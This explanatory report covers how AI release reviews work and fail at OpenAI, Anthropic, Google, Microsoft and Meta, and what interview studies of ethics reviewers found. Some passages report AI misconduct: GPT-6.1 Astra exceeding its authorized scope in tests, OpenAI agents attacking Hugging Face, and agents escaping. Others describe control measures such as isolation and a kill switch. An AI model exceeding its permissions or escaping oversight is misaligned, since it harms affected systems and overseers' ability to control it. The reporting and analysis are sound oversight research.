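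OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, propose a more limited release, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. The group's objections are therefore likely to concern when or how to release a model rather than whether to release it at all. Most problems can probably be fixed without abandoning the model, but advisers told to avoid disruption may hesitate to recommend a long delay.

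At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can decide without advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI writes can't "filibuster", so a few members can't block a model by never finishing their review. OpenAI's leaders can also release a model that the SAG has advised them to hold back.

OpenAI executives would find it hard to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice discreetly. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff elsewhere mostly lack the right to find out what reviewers recommended. OpenAI employees who learned that an executive had rejected the advice could complain through the company's procedure for raising concerns.

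### Who advises the chief executive

The SAG is a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The framework doesn't list the members or specify how many there are or which departments they must come from. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the SAG needs.

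The chief executive can thus choose his advisers and the person who settles their disagreements, then decide whether to take the advice. A member who keeps objecting to popular launches could lose their seat at the end of the year without being dismissed. OpenAI says the short terms combine fresh perspectives with continuity, and a group that never changed might well become complacent. But the company could get the same benefit if the directors made the appointments.

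The SAG can ask independent experts for opinions to consider as evidence, for instance on how useful a piece of biological advice would be to a terrorist. These opinions may give the SAG more influence than its formal position suggests, because an executive can't easily dismiss a virologist's written warning as a colleague's excessive caution. However, the SAG decides whether to ask for an opinion, and OpenAI doesn't require one for any release.

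### What the directors can stop

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees release decisions on behalf of OpenAI's directors. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, the Dutch technology site Tweakers reported.

OpenAI describes the committee's role more cautiously in the 2025 framework. The SSC gets "visibility" into the process, can review decisions, and can require information from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The directors can therefore block a launch, but the framework doesn't require them to review it first. A reversal after release is also much less effective, because OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't take back instructions a user has already copied.

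The directors may also know less than they would have under the original 2023 plan, in which the SAG was going to send its recommendations to them as well as to Altman. Under the 2025 version, the SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, and the SSC can require reports from those executives. If the SSC suspected Altman of misreporting the SAG's advice, it would do better to ask for the SAG's own documents, which it presumably could.

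In October 2025, OpenAI promised the SSC an "effective approval right", which may strengthen the committee. If this means OpenAI must get the committee's approval before each major release, the committee no longer has to notice a bad decision in time to reverse it.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it adopted the framework. That July, three anonymous employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the May deadline, according to Ayag's summary on the news site Rappler. One of them said the company had arranged a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process".

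Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied this and said the company "didn't cut corners". OpenAI had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Held acknowledged that the work had been stressful for employees.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company can complete every planned test and still leave itself no time to act on the results. For example, testers might discover on a Thursday that a model gives dangerous advice in Portuguese, and engineers might need three weeks to fix it. If the launch is on Monday, the reviewers have to persuade the chief executive to cancel an event that the whole company has been preparing for. If the launch is a month away, they can request the fix by email and engineers can finish it in time.

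The tests did take place, so the employees' complaint describes a different failure from a bypass. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o was dangerous. The three employees were anonymous, and Ayag's summary mentions no particular test that OpenAI left out. But planning a party in advance suggests that staff expected the release to be approved.

The 2025 framework handles frequent releases mainly through automated tests, which are fast enough to keep up. Staff periodically carry out deeper studies to check that the automated tests are still reliable. This should prevent some rushed testing, but the framework doesn't give the SAG a minimum period to read the reports, so a tight launch date could still limit how much the group can change.

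### Astra, and the release that OpenAI withheld

In 2026 OpenAI twice held back work on its most powerful models, starting with Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

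The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards that such a model needs. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the revision. The company described the safeguards it required in the same September statement that confirmed Astra's rating, and it began a limited release two days later, AFP reported. OpenAI did pause work, as the rule requires. But it seems to have settled at least part of the standard when it already had a finished model to release, and so had an obvious incentive to set a standard the model could pass.

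The second case is the better counterexample to GPT-4o. In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For instance, a model with this fault might change the settings on one database when it only had permission to repair another.

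Staff can argue in a Safeguards Report that a model consistently follows its instructions and that those instructions rule out severe harm. Evidence that a model exceeds its authority, such as this result, undermines that argument, so the SAG would have had good grounds to recommend against release. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would then have decided whether to release the model.

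It is unclear whether this happened. The SAG might have advised against the release, the executives might have acted before it finished its review, or the developers might have withdrawn the model themselves. The cancelled launch shows that a bad test result can lead OpenAI to give up a planned date, but it isn't good evidence of the SAG's influence unless someone can show what the group recommended.

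Circumstances had also changed a great deal since GPT-4o. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another incident in September had led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model that acted outside its authority was by then a commercial and legal danger as well as a safety problem, so executives may have needed little persuading.

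### Reviews before a model leaves research

The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do damage long before anyone asks to release it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

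The 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to review a model during development if forecasts suggested a severe risk, and it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities. But most of its procedure began with a proposed deployment, which may be months away for a model in training.

By November 2026 OpenAI was dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so there is one review before the company's own staff use the model and another before the public does.

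Isolation is the main protection during research. IT之家 reports that training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and that a central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own off switch.

The first gate matters because a model that passes it is no longer isolated. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI then depends much more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring that can detect attempts to get around restrictions or send out confidential data. A reviewer at this gate needs to know whether the model does what employees ask and stops where they tell it to. At the second gate, the reviewer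 also has to consider millions of users outside the company, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

The SAG may take part in these reviews, and the SSC oversees the process. The word "may" could narrow the SAG's role, because under the 2025 rules it assesses every deployment the framework covers, and it might now see only some of the moves between stages. However, a group of senior leaders probably could not examine every research model in detail and do it well.

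In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that Google DeepMind requires before some releases. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

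These rules put more of the burden on researchers, who previously had little to do with release reviews. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in August that staff couldn't proceed with their training runs until they met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That gives the rules more power over training runs than the SAG has ever had over a launch. But they came a month after a public disaster, and OpenAI may find it harder to stop a run when nothing has gone wrong for a year.

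### Anthropic's policy after version 3.0

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives the company's Responsible Scaling Officer their title. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel the documents in an updated version of Anthropic's policy.

A single officer has some advantages over a group. Employees know whom to approach with a problem, and the officer can't blame colleagues for a poor decision. But an impatient chief executive has only one person to win over. A group should be harder to pressure, although this advantage is smaller at OpenAI because the chair can decide for everyone.

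Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reorganised the policy around documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

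A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while an equally advanced and less careful one continues, the world may end up with the more dangerous model anyway. But the new condition lets Anthropic continue when it is level with its competitors, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Whoever applies the condition must also judge how far ahead Anthropic is. That depends on other companies' secret projects, so it can't be tested for in the way a safeguard failure can.

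OpenAI's framework also makes an allowance for competitors, but a more limited one. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements only if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

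At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate can refuse a release, and the directors can overrule a decision to release or to refuse. The SAG can argue for a refusal but cannot impose one. Anthropic's dropped pledge concerned when the company would stop developing a model, not how the officer, the chief executive and the directors divide the decision on a release. But without it, anyone at Anthropic who wants to call a halt can no longer point to a written promise and may first have to win an argument about the competition.

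## Reviews overruled, narrowed or replaced at Google, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's written rules let its chief executive release a model that its safety advisers want to hold back. Current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and internal documents from Meta, describe other ways a review can become less effective. A manager can edit the advice before decision-makers see it. Executives can give reviewers less time or fewer questions, close their team, or hand its work to somebody else. Reviewers can also approve something that the company later disowns.

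Few of these cases count as a bypass, in which a project goes ahead without a review the company's own rules required. Usually a review took place, or no known rule required one, and executives used powers they already had.

| Case | What failed | Did it break a written rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | A manager reportedly changed the reviewers' advice | Unclear |
| Google's faster reviews, 2022–2023 | Executives pressed for speed and lowered a standard | None known |
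| Google's research papers, 2020–2022 | Reviewers held back criticism of Google's technology | None known |
| Ethics teams at Microsoft (2023) and Google (2024) | The companies removed or moved the staff | None known |
| Meta's product risk reviews, 2025 | Software and product teams were to replace most human reviewers | Meta changed its own rule, but a US regulator also requires privacy reviews |
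| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Staff approved content that Meta later disowned | Meta says the content conflicted with its policies |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Reviewers may never see individual uses | None known, since Google had dropped its ban on weapons work |

### The Bard evaluation

Google had a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the *New York Times*. The report appears in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and hurried to launch the chatbot Bard.

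One employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

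Google's responsible innovation team, which ran the company's AI Principles reviews, formally evaluated Bard. The team had already recorded worries about chatbots, including false information, harm to users who became emotionally attached, and mass harassment online. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that two of the team's reviewers recommended in March that Google block Bard's release, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

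Gennai gave the two news organisations somewhat different replies. She told the *Times* that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had sent the expanded analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

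In the statements these reports quote, Gennai doesn't deny removing the recommendation but explains why she thought it didn't belong there. The factual dispute is mainly about severity, and both sides could be partly right, because a manager can add risks to a list while rating the existing ones as less serious. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle this.

Gennai's view of the reviewers' job seems to conflict with Google's summary of the procedure. *AI Principles review process* lets reviewers decide whether to pursue an application that affects a single product, and it states no exception for experiments. But Google describes the summary as high-level and notes that each review is unique, so the conflict is weak evidence that Gennai broke a rule.

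The executives probably had the authority to launch Bard. The group Gennai described sounds like the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), whose members come from the same three areas. In 2021 the council ruled that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review, and Bard went through some kind of review. So the executives don't seem to have bypassed the review process.

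It matters much more whether the executives knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the release. Executives are entitled to overrule their advisers, but if these executives didn't know about the objections, they made the decision with incomplete information. Gennai could have avoided the problem by forwarding the original recommendation with a note explaining why she disagreed.

Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. A small launch exposes fewer people to a fault before engineers can fix it. Some employees thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But its users were still members of the public, as were the users in Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

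### Faster reviews and a lower standard

In January 2023, two months before Bard's launch, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) relayed a *New York Times* report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. A company can speed up a review without making it less thorough, for example by cutting the time reviewers spend waiting for forms. The report describes a proposal, so it doesn't establish which part of the process Google shortened.

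The pressure on the ATRC is better documented. After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, the executive who had announced Google's review structure in 2018, told council members at a meeting that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai, who attended, later summarised Walker's message to her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line", according to a recording that the *Times* reviewed. Walker told the executives to fast-track AI projects, though Gennai said some of them replied that they would keep safety standards in place.

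Gennai was paraphrasing Walker, who may have been more tactful, but she was describing the meeting to colleagues and had no obvious reason to make her employer look reckless. A council of senior executives is most useful when it can refuse something the chief executive wants. Walker told this council what Pichai wanted before it considered the projects, although a chief executive is entitled to set priorities and the members remained free to object.

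Google, which rates products on several measures of readiness for release, also seems to have been ready to accept lower scores. Insurance Journal reports that in a December 2022 meeting, Gennai advised her team that products would still need 100% on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. It is hard to tell how bad that is without knowing what the score measured, since a fairness test might contain trivial items and a 99% standard could have been arbitrary. The reason for the change is more worrying than the number, because Gennai was responding to the pace of product releases, not to new evidence about which biases do harm.

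Google's ethics staff said the company had told them not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

Other companies also felt pressure to release AI products quickly. The Inquirer reported that Meta employees were circulating memos that urged faster approval of AI products, and OpenAI later reportedly planned a launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe. In an internal email in March 2023, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about problems the company could fix later, because the first company to launch a product wins in the long run.

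Schillace's argument works for faults the company can soon correct, such as a chatbot giving the wrong year for a battle. But another of Bard's testers thought its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death, and a later update wouldn't help a diver who had already followed them. Much of the purpose of a review is to separate these two kinds of fault before launch.

Two Google employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews at the company were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were reviews of research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and AI research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

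### The papers that Google held back

Google's review of research papers was stricter than its review of most products. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, wanted to publish a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Google blocked it, according to Communications Today.

Gebru left that December and Mitchell the following February. The *Times* reported that Google pushed both of them out, Gebru after she criticised its diversity efforts and Mitchell after it accused her of violating the code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. Bloomberg connects their departures more directly to a dispute over research. James Manyika, a senior vice-president who joined Google later, told Fortune (2022) that Gebru's departure was unfortunate and that "perhaps it could have been handled differently",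 but he didn't say that the reviewers had been wrong about the paper.

In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). She promised to double the ethics team. More staff and a new manager don't change the rules for approving a paper, and in June 2022 Google declined to say whether it had changed them, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Baker, a former team member, told Tech Brew that extra money was "not changing the power dynamics at all" because Google could still fire everybody the next day.

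A second dispute involved El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor at the École Polytechnique who worked part-time at Google. He wrote a paper that used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest AI models are more vulnerable to attack and create unusual privacy risks. The *Times* reported that in January 2022 Google refused to let him publish it. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he rejected them and released the paper through his university. An executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy problems.

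In Bloomberg's milder account, Google raised questions about El Mhamdi's use of his company affiliation on a late-2022 paper on the subject, and he volunteered to drop it rather than go through the process of defending the work. The two reports may describe different stages of one dispute, or different papers. In both, he was able to publish, but without Google's name on the work. He resigned in early 2023, citing "research censorship" as one of his reasons.

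A company has legitimate reasons to review its employees' papers, which might reveal a customer's data or a trade secret, or be wrong. Google's reviewers approved a paper on synthetic speech but withheld the code because there was a real danger of misuse. Gebru and Mitchell's paper posed a different problem for the company because it was about a technology Google hoped to sell. A reviewer can in good faith ask for a stronger argument in such a paper, but the author will find it hard to distinguish that request from an attempt to suppress the conclusion.

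None of these reports identifies a written rule that Google broke. The company could decide what its employees published under its name. But restricting such papers also limited the evidence available to its own product reviewers, who need to know how language models fail. Mitchell said she had been trying to help Google release products responsibly and avoid regulation, and that the company had "shot themselves in the foot".

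### Teams that Microsoft and Google broke up

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023). They trained product leaders and advised them on design. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's AI rules, and the team helped engineers apply them in products. A separate council judged sensitive uses.

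80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team* reports that a reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, an AI executive, assured those who remained that the team was "evolving". They joined daily meetings with the group building the Bing chatbot. After the chatbot launched, they recorded concerns that users might depend on it too much, believe its mistakes, or take it for a human. On 6 March 2023 they learned in a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

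Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which broke the story, reported that the team's closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Mackie's summary of Platformer's reporting attributes the decision largely to pressure from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, who wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) noted that Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work". Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

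Her reply is reasonable but incomplete. Every review that Microsoft required before the layoffs could still take place afterwards, and employees who understand ethics may do more good inside a product group than in a central team. But Microsoft relies on its staff to report sensitive uses, and a philosopher who attends the Bing meetings is more likely to spot one than an engineer working to a deadline.

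Five current and former employees told the *Times* that the Office's guidelines were not consistently enforced or followed, which is the strongest suggestion that Microsoft broke its own rules. The newspaper didn't link their claim to a particular requirement or product. Three people involved in the chatbot work also said that ethics experts couldn't get answers about the data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the training data. Both statements could be accurate if the ethics experts weren't among those people.

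Google's responsible innovation team had already moved once, into the compliance office. In January 2024, Gennai left and Google began to restructure the team, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90% of the team's members went to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The team had about 30 people and did more than 500 reviews in the previous year, including Bard's, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*, a summary of the Wired article.

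A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. This is possible, because people who think about harm fit naturally in trust and safety, but the main job there is to fight abuse of services Google already runs. Staff may have less time to ask whether the company should build a product at all, and urgent fraud cases will usually take priority over a proposal for next year. In 2026, Google moved a different responsibility team from Google DeepMind into the same global affairs division.

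Management can generally reorganise staff, and nobody has identified a rule that either company broke by doing so. The number of reviews before and after each change, and the share that ended in refusal, would be better evidence of the effect than team size, but neither company gave these figures in its replies.

### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

Microsoft and Google kept human reviewers after they broke up these teams, but Meta planned to do without them in most cases. For years its staff had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content, according to Allyn and Bond's NPR report, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before the company could send it to billions of users, according to The Public's Radio's copy of the same report.

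Internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks the software had found and the requirements to meet before launch. Human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those whose teams wanted more feedback.

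Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*. The documents also covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since some changes that affect young people, such as a new font in a teenager's settings menu, probably don't need expert review.

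But deciding which changes are low-risk was part of the assessors' job. Suppose a team wants to suggest AI characters to teenagers who are online late at night. On the questionnaire, the team could truthfully answer that the feature collects no new data and uses a chatbot that Meta has already approved. A human assessor might ask why the feature appears late at night. To raise the same concern, the software would need a question about timing or an accurate model of how teenagers behave. NPR's report includes the objection that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts".

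Automation has advantages for a company that updates its products constantly. People who review dozens of trivial changes a day start to skim, while software applies the same requirements every time. The new system could be safer overall if Meta used the time saved to examine the hardest tenth of its projects more closely. That would depend on those projects reaching the experts, which Meta could check by having assessors re-examine a random sample of the instant decisions.

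A product team that followed the new procedure wouldn't break Meta's internal rules, because Meta had changed them. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission also requires the company to carry out privacy reviews of its products, according to *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025). These reports don't establish that automated reviews would violate it. The agreement concerns privacy, so it may offer little protection against other harms, such as the spread of misleading content.

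Meta made an exception for the European Union because the law there is stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. Elsewhere, the review rule was Meta's own, so the company could change it when it found the old one too slow.

### Chatbot rules that Meta approved and then disowned

Human reviewers can miss problems too. In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

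Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Spokesman Andy Stone said this content was "inconsistent with our policies", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

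This is the most troubling case at the three companies because, as far as outsiders can tell, every formal step took place. Staff from several departments approved a written standard, no executive is known to have overruled them, and the published accounts don't mention a shortage of time. The case gives reason to doubt that Meta could solve its problems by going back to human reviewers, since human reviewers approved these rules.

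The approvers may not have read the whole document closely. A lawyer who receives 200 pages might check the sections on defamation and assume that a child-safety specialist is checking the rest. Meta later called including the passage an error, which fits this explanation. But the approvers may also have seen the passage and accepted it. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* points out that the standards listed outputs Meta would tolerate, which weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A reviewer could have read the document as a guide to borderline cases rather than a description of how the chatbots should behave. That would be a poor excuse, since reviewers should be especially careful about limits on what a chatbot may say to a child.

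Stone's statement makes it hard to say who broke which rule. If Meta's policies already prohibited this content, the approved standards contradicted them, and the people training the chatbots were using the more permissive text. A contractor who followed the standards would then have violated company policy. It would help to know which departments approved the passages on children and whether anyone objected.

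Reporters found the problem, which Meta's own reviewers had apparently missed. Senator Ed Markey, who had warned the company about minors and chatbots in 2023, wrote to it again after the Reuters report. His *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots entirely. Meta instead changed the chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romantic subjects.

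### Google's drone bid and its Pentagon contract

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest in early 2026 looks at first like a success for its reviewers. The contest, worth up to $100 million, was to build software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Google submitted a proposal on 25 January and withdrew on 11 February, according to the Korean journalist 김, in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*. Later stages would cover sharing information about targets and following an operation from "launch to termination".

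BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg examined. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". CNews' *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026) says that staff entered that explanation in the records after the withdrawal, and that the decision disappointed several employees on the project. A spokesperson said Google had chosen to concentrate on work where its models are most effective, and didn't answer questions about the ethics review.

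The order of events suggests that the review mattered, since Google had already passed the first round of the contest. But the executives may have stopped the project because Google was short of engineers, or for both reasons. If the reviewers did stop it, recording the decision as a staffing problem weakens it as a precedent, because a salesperson with a similar proposal could conclude that Google only needs a bigger team.

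At about the same time, Google made a much broader agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI models for any "lawful governmental purpose", and more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work. Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to 김's account of reporting by The Information, the agreement gives Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that by October the departure of two Google DeepMind researchers had drawn further attention to the oversight Google says it applies to such work.

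In 2025, Google removed its promise not to build weapons, so the contract breaks no known company rule. The reviewers received the drone contest as a specific proposal, with a customer, a purpose and a description of each stage. But the contract allows any lawful purpose, so the Pentagon could use Google's models for something similar without sending Google a proposal to review.

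## What studies of company reviewers have found

Most disputes over reviews at AI companies became public because somebody complained or a reporter asked. Researchers have studied the more ordinary work of company ethics staff, mainly through interviews. Three interview studies published between 2019 and 2023 describe similar obstacles, and newer research suggests that many of these obstacles remain. Many of the interviewees advised product teams but had no formal power over launches, so the studies are most informative about companies where review is still informal.

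### Who the researchers interviewed

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people from established companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. They also drew on industry meetings they had attended and on their earlier fieldwork. They call the interviewees "ethics owners", because in corporate language a project's owner is responsible for it across several divisions. One interviewee had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic business customers.

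For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, including lawyers, engineers and product managers, from 19 organisations in late 2019. Twenty-one worked in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI individually rather than in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The researchers found some participants by asking interviewees to recommend others. People talk more openly about a sensitive subject to someone a colleague trusts, but this method can also produce a group with similar views.

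For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. These refusals could have skewed the results in either direction, since people with the worst experiences may be the least free to discuss them, and contented reviewers may see no reason to be interviewed.

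### Why reviewers depend on goodwill

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study. The difficulty was that senior managers seldom required teams to consult them or gave them authority to demand changes before a launch. They had to persuade people instead. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to find out who had the most influence on a team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. (The names are pseudonyms.)

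Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs", a term adapted from research on how individuals change institutions from within. Some were evidently good at this work, but the method gives inconsistent results because staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. The products that most need a review may therefore be the least likely to get one. The researchers also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

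A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if a review is a roadblock that adds no value, people "literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Reviewers therefore have a reason to be useful and quick, but also to avoid raising objections that would make a team stop coming back. This gives teams that can skip review considerable power over their reviewers.

Persuasion can be risky for the person doing it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one to tell a team to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues report that staff from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure more. In Rakova and colleagues' interviews, a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but said that more senior people made the decisions. Some practitioners invoked outside authority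 by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem.

A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies with a more formal system, which required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Most of these interviewees liked the system, and one said it caught problems that staff with little training would have missed. "Sensitive use" is Microsoft's term, but the researchers don't name any of the companies. Approval from a few employees is modest evidence, but it fits the rest of the study, because reviewers don't need to be invited when review is required.

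### Why product measures outweigh ethical ones

Technology companies often organise work around a "North Star" metric that many teams try to raise, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depend on contributing to it and on launching products on time. A product manager who delays a launch to investigate possible harm therefore hurts their own chances of promotion, even if the delay helps the company.

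Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student they call James, who had interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. The comparison is unequal because a company can measure within a week how much a restriction reduces engagement, but nobody can count the assaults it may prevent.

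Reviewers in Rakova and colleagues' study often had to describe their own performance in terms of clicks, new users, or how many customers left. Some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, which is sensible but applies only to harms that eventually cost the company money.

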